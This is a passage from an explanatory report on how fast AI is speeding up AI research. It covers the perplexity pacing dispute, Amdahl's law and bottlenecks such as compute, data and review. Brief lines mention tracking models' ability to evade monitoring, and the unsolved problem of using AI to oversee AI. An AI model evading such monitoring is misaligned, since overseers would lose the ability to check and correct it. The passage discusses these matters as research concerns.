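The measured speed also depends on the scale used for capability, and in late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed in public about one scale. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to compare their progress and set shared safety standards. Lower perplexity is better. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Researchers often give the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

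OpenAI measures perplexity after pre-training, on internal code that it keeps out of the training data. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Pachocki, the chief scientist, wanted companies to agree on limits that they would not cross until they could monitor AI behaviour well enough. Sam Altman publicly backed common limits, and on 30 November he and Greg Brockman published a further essay, which named no outside body to verify the scores.

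Perplexity can be a misleading measure of how fast OpenAI's models have improved. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the score barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then improved greatly up to GPT-6.2. Compared with that nearly flat period, almost any later improvement counts as an enormous speed-up. But OpenAI's models became much more capable during those three years, mainly through post-training and reasoning, which perplexity does not measure because it is a pre-training score.

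Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The main one is that it misses reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures that Kaplan used, with scores from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index:

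| OpenAI model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

Progress from GPT-4o to o3 was almost zero by one measure and 22 points by the other. A cap on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, even though o3 is more capable.

Kaplan also objects, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), that developers could easily make the score worse without weakening the model, and that a cap would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that a model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. They expect auditors to notice such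 a crude trick, though not necessarily a subtler change in training, and they still support the proposal as part of a larger scheme.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much improvement perplexity misses. It uses perplexity and release date to predict the Epoch index scores of 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with equal perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. That is 52% of the 13.3 points a year by which the best open-weight reasoning models improved overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). The result held for code, web text and other data, which somewhat weakens another criticism, that OpenAI's scores improved because newer models train more on code. The result may not apply to the leading companies' closed models.

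Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity omits advances outside pre-training and is hard to compare across companies. Anthropic measures loss on its own code too, so the two companies' curves can be compared in shape but not in height. Kaplan would rather track capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

A capability index avoids perplexity's largest gap, but converting points per year into a speed-up requires assuming that a point near the top of the scale represents as much progress as a point lower down. Lorica reports that METR's estimate for Anthropic ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. A claim of tenfold progress would be much more convincing if it held on several measures, including one that covers the whole of training.

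### Common errors in published claims

In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document about the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic reported a fourfold "productivity uplift" from a staff survey. It said doubling overall progress would take an uplift about ten times larger, or roughly 40-fold. Redwood Research objected that this was hard to reconcile with a fourfold labour uplift. Such an uplift would already make software progress about 2.15 times as fast and overall progress about 1.75 times as fast, according to Greenblatt's formula. Greenblatt thought the real labour uplift was nearer 1.55 and asked Anthropic to publish the survey question.

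The wording matters because people may instead estimate how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI. That estimate tends to overstate labour uplift, because people take on extra tasks when AI makes them quick to do. A researcher who asks an agent for 40 charts when 4 would have been enough may truthfully say that the charts would have taken ten times as long by hand. Without AI, however, the researcher would have drawn only 4.

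Shares of work cause a similar error. If AI writes 80% of a company's code, people write only a fifth of it, which can sound like a fivefold speed-up. But they also have to instruct the agents and check the results, and code is only one part of research. Other common claims need similar care:

| Wording | Likely error | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| "AI does 90% of our research" | Treating a share of work as a tenfold speed-up | The time people spend on instructions, checking and the remaining 10% |
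| "Like having 10,000 more researchers" | Treating more workers as faster workers | Whether the number describes copies or speed |
| "Our research is ten times faster" | Treating labour or software progress as overall progress | What exactly was measured, and whether it includes compute growth |
| "Effective compute grew tenfold this year" | Treating a rate of progress as a speed-up | Growth in earlier years, which was already about tenfold by one estimate |
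| "Progress has doubled thanks to AI" | Giving AI the credit for extra chips, staff or new training methods | A separate estimate of AI's contribution |
| "Ten times faster than before" | Choosing a slow or vague baseline | The exact years, and the yardstick used in both periods |

Baselines can also shift between announcements. A company might say three years in a row that its progress is "twice as fast". The total speed-up is eightfold if each claim is relative to the year before, but only twofold if all three are relative to the same early year.

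## Calculating the limit with Amdahl's law

If a claim specifies what has become ten times faster and since when, Amdahl's law can be used to calculate whether that speed-up is possible. The calculation requires knowing how much time each part of the work originally took. The parts that don't get faster limit the speed-up of the whole, and their share of the original time determines the limit.

### An argument about computers with many processors

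Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, argued in an April 1967 conference paper, *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities*, that many processors working on one problem could not share all of the work. He was responding to some engineers who believed that single processors had reached their limits and that the next large gains would come from connecting many of them. About 40% of executed instructions were "housekeeping", such as moving data around, and this share had barely changed in ten years. Amdahl thought a machine dedicated to one purpose might halve the share, but that a cut to a third was highly improbable. The housekeeping appeared to be sequential, so extra processors would not shorten it. He concluded that it would limit a dedicated machine with many processors to five to seven times the speed of a sequential one.

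Simple division gives about the same answer. Half of 40% is 20%, and a job that always needs at least 20% of its original time can be done at most 5 times as fast. A third of 40% is about 13%, which gives a limit of 7.5.

The printed paper contains no formula. According to HPCwire's *Gene Amdahl a personal tribute* (2015), Amdahl showed one on his slides, and Willis Ware called it "Amdahl's law" in a RAND report three years later. His target was the Illiac IV, a planned computer in which one control unit would direct many arithmetic units. In *Computer Architecture and Amdahl's Law* (2007), Amdahl recalls that nobody at the conference challenged the formula, although some thought he had underestimated how much of the work could run in parallel. He had never called it a law, and considered it an upper limit for one type of machine.

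Applying Amdahl's law to a research company takes it well beyond its original purpose. The arithmetic holds for any job whose steps happen one after another, but AI research may not work that way.

### From a sum of times to a ceiling

Suppose a job takes 1 unit of time in the baseline period. AI speeds up the part that took a share p of that time, and makes it s times faster. The rest of the job takes as long as before, so:

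new time = (1 − p) + p/s

The speed-up factor S is the old time divided by the new time:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, applies this to chip design. If engineers spend 20% of their time producing a candidate design, and AI makes that step 20 times faster, the new time is 0.8 + 0.01 = 0.81. The whole job goes only 1.235 times as fast. (The 20% is an illustration, not a measurement.)

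As s grows, p/s shrinks towards zero, and S approaches a ceiling:

highest possible S = 1 / (1 − p)

For Wang's engineers, the maximum speed-up is 1.25 times, so the twentyfold improvement already gives them nearly all the benefit they can get from faster design. *Retrospective on Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era* (Hill and Marty, 2017) gives the example of a program that spends 75% of its time in one function. Even if that function became infinitely fast, the program would run only four times as fast.

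Most jobs have more than two parts. If the parts took shares p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on of the original time, and become s₁, s₂, s₃ times faster, then:

S = 1 / (p₁/s₁ + p₂/s₂ + p₃/s₃ + …)

A part has a factor of 1 if its speed does not change, and below 1 if it becomes slower. Averaging the factors gives the wrong overall speed-up. If half of a job becomes 100 times faster and the other half stays the same, the average factor is about 50, but the whole job goes only 1.98 times as fast.

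### What a tenfold speed-up requires

For a tenfold speed-up, a job that took 100 days must take 10. Those 10 days must include both the work that isn't sped up and the time the faster parts still need. Setting S to 10 in the formula and solving for s gives s = p / (p − 0.9).

| Share of time that gets faster (p) | Ceiling | How much faster that part must go for a tenfold speed-up |
|---|---|---|
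| 50% | 2 | Impossible |
| 80% | 5 | Impossible |
| 90% | 10 | It must take no time at all |
| 91% | 11.1 | 91 times |
| 92% | 12.5 | 46 times |
| 95% | 20 | 19 times |
| 99% | 100 | 11 times |
| 100% | None | 10 times |

When the share of work that can be sped up is just above 90%, small changes in that share greatly change how much faster the work must go. If 8% of the work stays slow, the rest has to go 46 times faster, but if 10% stays slow, no finite improvement is enough. Few organisations know how they spend their time to within two percentage points, so a calculation that puts a company just above or just below 90% is weak evidence about whether it can reach a tenfold speed-up. If 30% of the work really does stay slow, a tenfold speed-up is far out of reach.

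### A research project of 100 days

In a hypothetical project, a team takes 100 days to develop and test the filter for badly written web pages. It spends 45 days on coding, 20 on planning and analysis, 10 in meetings and 25 waiting for experiments. AI then makes the coding, planning and analysis ten times faster.

| Activity | Before | After | Share of time after | If everything except waiting took no time |
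|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 45 days | 4.5 days | 11% | 0 |
| Planning and analysis | 20 days | 2 days | 5% | 0 |
| Meetings | 10 days | 10 days | 24% | 0 |
| Waiting for experiments | 25 days | 25 days | 60% | 25 days |
| Total | 100 days | 41.5 days | 100% | 25 days |
| Speed-up factor | 1 | 2.4 | | 4 |

AI has made nearly two thirds of the work ten times as fast, but the whole project is only 2.4 times as fast. The experiments take as long as before, so waiting for them now takes up 60% of the project's time, up from 25%. Even if AI did all the other work instantly, the project would still take 25 days instead of the original 100, so the maximum speed-up is fourfold.

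Further progress in coding would now help very little. Making coding 100 times faster than at the start, rather than 10 times, would save about four days and raise the overall speed-up to 2.7. Halving the wait for experiments instead would save 12.5 days and raise the overall speed-up to 3.4.

To finish in 10 days, the team has to shorten the wait for experiments as well. If everything else became 10 times faster, it would take 7.5 days and leave 2.5 for experiments, which would also have to run 10 times faster. If everything else became 100 times faster, experiments would still have to run 2.7 times faster. Even if everything else took no time, experiments would have to run 2.5 times faster.

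The team's own work, which is everything except the waiting, falls from 75 days to 16.5, a labour uplift of about 4.5.

### When the assumptions fail

The calculation assumes that the amount and quality of the work stay the same, that steps do not overlap, and that the team cannot bypass any of them. *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026), a paper on computer design, says that the usual formula also assumes a fixed division between the work that processors can share and the work they cannot. It argues that this assumption no longer suits modern machines, which combine many kinds of processor. Research teams also redistribute their work when their tools change.

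If AI produces work faster but less carefully, the steps it does not speed up can take longer, which offsets some of the time saved. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, at 718 firms. AI assistants and agents both made coding more productive, but software output did not rise in proportion. With agents, code reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes a similar gap between the code developers write with AI and the software they release. If discussing and reviewing the extra code doubled the time the team spent in meetings, the 100-day project would take 51.5 days, and its speed-up would fall from 2.4 to 1.9.

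The delay can be worse when reviewers can check only a fixed number of changes a day. If agents submit 30 changes a day and people can check 20, the backlog grows by 10 every day and the wait keeps getting longer. Wang suggests using quick tests to decide which changes go on to the slower check, without letting them replace it. Anthropic similarly reports that its staff now produce far more proposals and tools than the company has the capacity to pursue.

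Overlap between activities can raise or lower the speed-up. Suppose the team had always done 25 of its 45 days of coding while experiments were running. The project would then have taken 75 days, although its activities still add up to 100. Making that part of the coding faster saves no time, because the team has to wait for the experiments anyway. With coding, planning and analysis ten times faster, the project takes 39 days, a speed-up of only 1.9. But if the steps used to follow one another and AI lets the team do all its other work during the experiments, the project falls from 100 days to 25, a speed-up of 4. The speed-up therefore depends on the critical path, the longest chain of steps that have to wait for one another.

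People can also avoid part of a slow step. In another of Wang's invented cases, a change to a chip takes 20 units of time to design, 10 to coordinate and 70 to verify. Making design 20 times faster speeds up the whole job by a factor of 1.23. If engineers can also safely reuse three quarters of their earlier verification results, with record-keeping adding 4 units of time, the factor rises to 3.08.

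This assumption explains most of the difference between Amdahl's law and the square-root rule that Cotra uses. For a labour uplift of 4.5, the square-root rule gives a speed-up of 2.1, close to the project's 2.4. For an uplift of 100, it gives 10, while Amdahl's law gives only 3.9 for the same project. The square-root rule has no ceiling because it allows extra labour to partly make up for any shortage of experiments, which Amdahl's law rules out.

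Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, applies Amdahl's reasoning to the people who direct AI agents. Liang treats a task as a long series of decisions. Agents can make the routine ones, but a certain share are novel, meaning the agent cannot infer what the person wants. In this model, better agents reduce the human effort per decision, but a task twice as large still needs about twice as much effort. In one simulation where 30% of the decisions were novel, a more accurate agent that corrected most of its own mistakes cut human effort per decision from 0.84 units to 0.36.

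Liang explicitly assumes that human effort grows in proportion to the task, so the simulation cannot confirm it. Liang also explains how the model's assumptions could fail. People may not need to inspect results that a computer can check, such as a mathematical proof or code with good tests. An agent that learned during a task might need less and less instruction, so a much longer task would take only slightly more of a person's time. Liang considers this kind of learning the most likely way for the model to fail.

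### Gustafson's reply: people change the work

*Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) reported speed-ups that seemed to exceed Amdahl's limit. Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories ran three scientific programs on a machine with 1,024 processors. On a single processor, sequential work took between 0.4% and 0.8% of the time, so Amdahl's formula predicts speed-ups of roughly 110 to 200. The measured speed-ups were between 1,016 and 1,021.

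The programs achieved this by doing more work. Gustafson observed that scientists with a more powerful computer rarely use it to run the same problem. They use a finer grid or more time steps, enlarging the job until it takes as long as they are willing to wait. Loading the program and handling its data take about as long as before, so nearly all the extra work is in the part that the processors can share.

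Gustafson therefore held the running time constant and asked how long the larger job would have taken on one processor. In terms of AI, let q be the share of time that the team now spends on work that AI makes s times faster:

scaled speed-up = (1 − q) + q × s

Suppose the team in the example still takes 100 days but uses AI to attempt a larger project. The team still spends 25 days waiting and 10 in meetings. In the other 65 days, it does coding, planning and analysis that would have taken 650 days without AI. The whole project would then have taken 685 days, so the scaled speed-up is 6.85, compared with 2.4 for the original project.

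The two formulas do not conflict; their results differ because they describe different projects. Shi (1996) argues in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* that they are identical and that the dispute arose from misunderstanding them. In the larger project, the 35 slow days are only about 5% of the 685 days the work would have taken without AI. Using the other 95% as p in Amdahl's formula also gives 6.85.

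How well Gustafson's reply applies to AI R&D depends largely on whether the slow part of the work grows with the rest. Loading a program takes about as long for a large simulation as for a small one, but testing ten times as many ideas for filters may take ten times as many experiments. If waiting and meetings grow in step with coding and planning, the speed-up is still 2.4, however large the project becomes. The reply is strongest for work that needs few extra experiments, such as fixing software bugs.

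For example, Anthropic reports that in April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, and without AI the company would probably not have done the work at all. Claude made the fixes much faster than a person would have, but it did not save the company four years in developing its next model.

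Extra work also doesn't always produce a proportional benefit. *Speeding Up Parallel Processing* (1988) distinguishes between doing more computation and solving a larger problem. In a three-dimensional simulation, for example, halving the grid spacing gives eight times as many points and often requires twice as many time steps, so it takes 16 times the work. At that rate, a thousand times as much work would make the grid less than six times finer.

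The same applies to research, as with the 40 charts described earlier. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, describes colleagues using AI to draw diagrams of how a project's tasks depend on one another, or to redo a project's entire statistical analysis for one check. Kwa calls such extras "Cadillac tasks", a term from Tom Cunningham.

AI has almost certainly changed the mix of work at Anthropic. Its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Kwa assumes that coding used to take half of researchers' time. If each piece of code still needed as much planning, analysis and other work as before, and AI did not speed up that work, even instant coding could only have doubled the amount of code. Some of the increase may be because AI uses more lines to do the same thing. In a METR trial with developers in early 2025, code written with AI was between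 1.22 and 2.57 times as long (95% confidence interval). But dividing the eightfold increase by 2.57 still leaves a threefold increase. Researchers must therefore be doing a different mix of work, unless coding used to take much more than half of their time or AI has sped up the rest as well. Kwa estimates that coding agents have more than doubled what researchers achieve, though others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusions.

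### Errors in applying the law

Amdahl's law uses shares of time, but people often use shares of something else. Suppose a project consists of 20 tasks and AI makes 19 of them almost instant. If the last task took half of the original time, the ceiling on the speed-up is 2, but using the share of tasks, 95%, would give a ceiling of 20. Shares of code or of salary costs can mislead in the same way.

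Another error is to use the number of agents as the speed-up factor s, since having more workers is not the same as having faster ones. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that the useful amount of research effort is limited by either the number of workers or the means of dividing and coordinating their work, whichever is scarcer. Amdahl did put the number of arithmetic units into his formula, but he described this as giving the Illiac IV the benefit of the doubt.

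People can also mix time shares from different periods. After the speed-up in the example, waiting takes 60% of the team's time, so the project could still become at most 1.66 times faster than it is now. Multiplying 1.66 by the 2.4 that the team has already gained gives the original ceiling of 4, which is relative to the original 100 days. Coding now takes only 11% of the time because AI has made it fast, so its small share does not mean that speeding it up was unimportant.

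A speed-up in one part of a company's work doesn't carry over in full to its overall progress. *My picture of the present in AI*, from earlier in 2026, estimates that AI was making engineering about 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The limit therefore has to be calculated separately for engineering, research labour, software progress and overall AI progress.

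The most consequential mistake is to assume that each task will always take the same share of researchers' time as it does today. These shares change even when nobody removes a bottleneck. Kwa's figures for Anthropic are consistent with coding now taking 17% of researchers' time if AI makes coding 23 times faster, or 83% if AI makes it 4.8 times faster. Companies also have a strong incentive to speed up whichever step has become the slowest, and much of the dispute in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* is about how far they can do so.

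Amdahl acknowledged in 1967 that engineers had overcome one bottleneck after another, although it was hard to foresee how they would overcome the next. The ceiling of 4 in the example applies only while the experiments take 25 days. If the team could get the same information in 5 days, the ceiling would be 20, and a tenfold speed-up would require all the other work to go 15 times faster.

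## Finding the slow parts: experiments, training runs, chips and physical work

To raise the limit on its speed-up, a company has to know which parts of its work will stay slow. METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), a short note on the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, lists data, training compute, inference compute and experiments among the bottlenecks that could gradually halt an acceleration. It reports no overwhelming evidence for any of them. Human approval, chip manufacture and laboratory work are slow too, but some of these steps hardly affect AI software research.

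### Bottleneck or delay?

A slow step is a bottleneck if removing it would speed up the whole process. Otherwise it is only a delay. Suppose each test of a text filter takes 30 days, and a company can run as many tests at once as it likes. The wait is then only a delay, because ten times as many ideas still give ten times as many results a month. But if each test has to build on the result of the one before, the wait is a bottleneck, because only 12 tests fit into a year.

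Safety testing before a public release can be a delay in this sense. Chan and colleagues point out that AI companies use their new models internally first. If researchers already have the new model, three weeks of testing postpone public access without slowing work on its successor. The testing would slow that work if researchers also had to wait for the model.

A restriction at OpenAI shows how hard it can be to tell the two apart. On 7 August 2026, after preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, the company required staff to run it in more secure environments. Over the following week, the compute allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, making up for about 85% of the fall. These percentages imply that the total dropped by only about 2%.

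The restriction severely limited work on Astra but barely reduced chip use. Researchers evidently had other experiments ready to run, which suggests chips were scarce. But the figures measure chip use, not results, and an experiment on an older model may be less useful than one on Astra.

### Three loops with different delays

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three ways AI can help produce better AI. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, data and post-training. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips, and TSMC, which makes them. Existing factories then produce better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots mine raw materials and build more factories and chips.

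| Loop | Main delay | Rough length in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a new model | About 3 months, and much less for post-training |
| Chip technology | Fitting new technology into factories and making a stock of new chips | Many months |
| Chip production | Building new factories | Years |

Forethought expects AI to automate the software loop first, because the work is digital, AI companies can generate the data they need to automate it, and results come back sooner. An explosion could come from this loop alone, from software and chip technology together, or from all three loops, which Forethought calls a "full-stack" explosion. If the software loop is too weak, the others could still produce an explosion, though probably a less sudden one.

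A slow step can therefore prevent a tenfold speed-up in software research only if it is part of the software loop or limits something the loop needs. Building a chip factory is outside the loop, but the supply of chips still limits how many experiments researchers can run.

### Experiments waiting for chips

AI research needs both thinking and compute, the two inputs considered in Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). An experiment has to wait for free chips and then run, and both times vary. Aschenbrenner notes in *Situational Awareness* that the original transformer took a few days to train on eight chips. An experiment on a model close to the size of today's leading ones needs far more compute.

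More thinking does not directly shorten the wait for experimental results. If a company's chips can complete 50 experiments a week and its agents propose 500, it still gets 50 results. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, as researchers used coding agents more. The company's compute had also grown significantly, so we can't tell from this record how much the agents contributed. OpenAI expects compute to become a more important limit as other bottlenecks diminish.

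One way around the shortage is to run small experiments that predict the results of large ones. According to Forethought, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of its training compute. But predicting how one design will behave at a larger scale is easier than predicting which of two designs will be better. In the comparison described earlier, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM was about four times as large in the bigger run, so a team with only the small run would have greatly underestimated it. Such a team might also drop a design whose advantage appears only at the larger scale.

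Better software also reduces the computing time experiments need. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns against reading these results as a speed-up of real training, because they depend on how much the original code can be improved.

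More efficient software may not let a company run more experiments. Suppose a useful test always needs 1% of the main training run's compute, and the company reserves as much compute for tests as for that run, so it can run 100 tests. If its software becomes ten times as efficient, both the tests and the main run produce more capable models, but the company can still run only 100 tests. Chan and colleagues report that the limited data available suggest a software-driven explosion would be impossible in this case. It is unknown whether experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs.

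Researchers can also waste less compute. In 2024, colleagues at AI companies gave Aschenbrenner an informal estimate that most projects could cut their compute use by a factor of 3 to 10 if researchers avoided trivial bugs, got experiments right the first time and ran only the most informative ones. Even if the estimate is right, a company can make most of this saving only once, because it cannot remove the same bugs again.

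### Training runs and the need to start again

Training a leading model can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Epoch AI estimates that the length of training runs has grown by about 40% a year since 2020. Better planning can improve a run, but the chips still have to do the calculations. Using more chips shortens a run only if the company has them and can divide the work among them efficiently.

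Companies partly choose how long a training run lasts, however. On the same chips, a longer run uses more compute, but it may commit the company to older algorithms. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) argued that runs were unlikely to last more than 14 to 15 months, because a run that started later with better hardware and algorithms would overtake them. Epoch AI gives a limit of about nine months, which leading models would reach around 2027 if the trend continued.

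Faster research makes shorter training runs more attractive. Suppose algorithms normally become three times as efficient every year, and a company wants the best model it can get in 90 days. It can train for 90 days with today's algorithms, or spend 60 days on research and then train for 30 days on the same chips.

| Pace of software progress | Efficiency gain in 60 days | Effective compute of the 30-day run, compared with the 90-day run |
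|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.2 times | 0.4 times |
| Ten times baseline | 6.1 times | 2 times |

The longer run is clearly better at the baseline pace, but at ten times that pace, the shorter run gives twice as much effective compute while using only a third as much actual compute. So even if a training run takes three months today, runs might not take that long if research became ten times faster.

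But shortening training runs leaves less of any efficiency gain for improving capability. In an example from Forethought, if training becomes 30 times as efficient, a company could use a factor of 3 to shorten a two-month run to 20 days, leaving a factor of 10, rather than the full 30, to train a more capable model.

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, estimates how much retraining models from scratch would slow an intelligence explosion. It assumes that software has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. To halve the training time as well, a company needs one more doubling, which lets it train an equally capable model with half the compute. That makes six doublings instead of five, so the acceleration takes about 20% longer. If one doubling were enough to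 double the pace, retraining would raise the requirement to two and slow the acceleration much more.

The 20% figure assumes that companies shorten their runs gradually as research gets faster. The slowdown is larger if AI takes over research suddenly, while runs are still long. A second model starts with software already improving about ten times as fast as in 2025. The table shows how long capability takes to reach infinity in this model.

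| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Without retraining | With retraining, first run 100 days | With retraining, first run 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 16 months | 10 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 4.6 months | 3.2 months |

Retraining roughly triples the time if the first run lasts 100 days and doubles it if the run lasts 30 days. In either case, it does not stop the acceleration as long as the company can keep dividing the work among its chips.

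A company can avoid some retraining by improving an existing model with better tools, new instructions or further post-training. Forethought cites an analysis in which a single such improvement often helped as much in a particular domain as using five times the training compute. OpenAI's progress from GPT-4o to o3 suggests that these gains can be large, since pre-training loss barely changed. But post-training is taking longer, and Chan and colleagues consider it unclear how far a company can go without training a new model from scratch.

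### Data from people and the physical world

Some training data can only come from people, and they don't write more when AI research speeds up. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet data will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress.

Computers can generate other data themselves. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes virtual environments in which a model can attempt a task potentially billions of times and learn from its scores. The program AlphaZero mastered chess this way in four hours. An agent can similarly change a training program, run it and learn from the result. But a computer can play a game of chess very quickly, whereas each attempt at AI research may require another experiment on scarce chips.

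Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) identifies two ways in which data could slow the software loop. Companies now improve their data partly by paying experts to demonstrate tasks. Once AI is better than the experts, the experts can no longer provide better examples, so AI has to use time and compute to create them.

Today's models understand the transformer well because people have produced millions of articles, tutorials and programs about it. If agents invented a replacement, the next model would have no such material to learn from. A few papers by AI would not be enough, because current models need many more examples than people do. Agents could write a large and varied collection of examples, but this would take extra work, which Forethought calls a "paradigm tax".

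Forethought thinks both problems would slow every step by about the same proportion, so progress could still accelerate. It would be surprised if they made a software-driven explosion take more than twice as long. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, and even a twofold slowdown could keep research below the tenfold threshold. If research would otherwise go ten times faster and a lack of data halves its pace, it goes only five times faster, even if it is still accelerating.

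### Human review, approval and safety testing

Human code review is a slow step in the software loop, and giving an agent more time to think does not help a person read its code faster. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer based on Claude now checks proposed changes before they enter the codebase. In Anthropic's test on past changes, the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, which its engineers had missed. This makes it a useful addition, but relying on it alone would still let serious errors through.

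Agents have already reduced some of the time researchers spend waiting for colleagues. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours to help researchers fix their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026 as agents got better at this work, and one team stopped holding the sessions.

Approval and safety testing differ from a training run because people decide how long they should take. OpenAI chose to pause training for two weeks, and a company under competitive pressure could choose to do less testing, which would speed up research but make it more dangerous. AI could carry out more of the tests, but Chan and colleagues say that the problem of using AI reliably to oversee other AI is still unsolved, and that recent systems have become harder to oversee.

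Governments could also slow the loop deliberately. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring independent evaluation before companies use new systems internally. If every new generation needed four weeks of evaluation before researchers could use it to start on the next, there could be at most 13 generations a year. Researchers could still improve their tools and run other experiments during those weeks, so the effect on overall progress would depend on how much they needed the new model.

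### Chips, data centres and power

AI can speed up the calculations and design work behind a new chip, but engineers still have to test new chip technology physically. Forethought also expects chip research to be harder to automate than AI research, because the tasks are more varied and much of the knowledge passes from experienced engineers to their apprentices, outside AI companies. Once a design is ready, factories may need new equipment or processes before they can mass-produce the chip.

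A chip design that existing factories can make without refitting avoids part of this delay, but it doesn't improve the chips already in data centres. AI might also find quicker ways to build factories, but someone still has to construct the buildings and install the machines. Robots could eventually do this work, though Forethought notes that robotics has been a relatively slow area of AI.

Larger compute projects also take longer to build. Epoch AI's best guess, in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, is that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to lead times. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had more than $15 billion of compute, growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it to around 2035. A company's largest training runs could grow faster than its total compute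 for a while if it devoted a larger share of its chips to them.

Anthropic also names electricity grid expansion and the speed of connections between chips as possible limits. More intelligence might help plan a power line better, but the line would still have to be physically built.

Long construction times become a bottleneck when demand rises unexpectedly. If chips and data centres take two years to build, a company that ordered enough of them in advance still receives new ones every month. But a sudden tenfold speed-up in software research would raise demand beyond what the company had ordered, and new orders would not help for two years.

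If a company's compute grows 2.2-fold a year, it doubles in about ten and a half months. In that time, software research at ten times the baseline pace would make almost nine baseline years of progress. Testing ten times as many ideas in a year with 2.2 times the compute would leave each idea with 22% as much compute as before. If researchers could make up for the shortage with experiments that needed less compute, software progress could stay ten times faster while chip supply grew at nearly its old rate. Otherwise, slow chip production would hold back software research too.

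### Biology, materials and the use of AI in other fields

AI researchers can work entirely on computers, so the software loop does not need a chemistry laboratory. Materials research can matter for the chip technology loop, since a better material may make a better chip. Drug trials are not part of any of the three loops, so they can remain slow without preventing an intelligence explosion, but they limit how soon patients benefit from one.

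Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, with three spent finding a promising molecule and seven on trials and approval. If AI makes the search ten times faster, the total falls from 10 years to 7.3, so the whole process is only 1.37 times as fast. Faster AI research would not guarantee even this speed-up, because the resulting models would still have to be good at finding drugs.

AI might help by choosing molecules that are less likely to fail, or by designing trials that can test several treatments at once. That could produce more new drugs each year without making each trial much shorter. Anthropic expects better AI to make clinical trials more productive, but notes that AI cannot reveal the effects of taking a drug for decades before those decades have passed.

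Chan and colleagues mention similar limits in other fields, including the time companies need to build supply chains for specialised materials and comply with regulations. They also warn that some dangers may face fewer delays than the defences against them. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but viruses spread by themselves, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to each patient.

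In ordinary jobs, collecting the training data may be quicker than persuading people to share it. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in one occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, the recordings would give AI about 300 years of experience to learn from. Companies might refuse, since the recordings could help their competitors, and a job that only one person does would take longer to learn. Forethought still expects AI to learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of a software-driven intelligence explosion.

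## Checking whether faster or more numerous AI workers can get round the slow parts

A slow step limits research only until someone finds a way round it. AI workers may think faster than people, and a company can run many copies of them. They might also plan research that relies less on the slow step. In 2025, critics and defenders of the AI 2027 scenario argued about how much these advantages could achieve.

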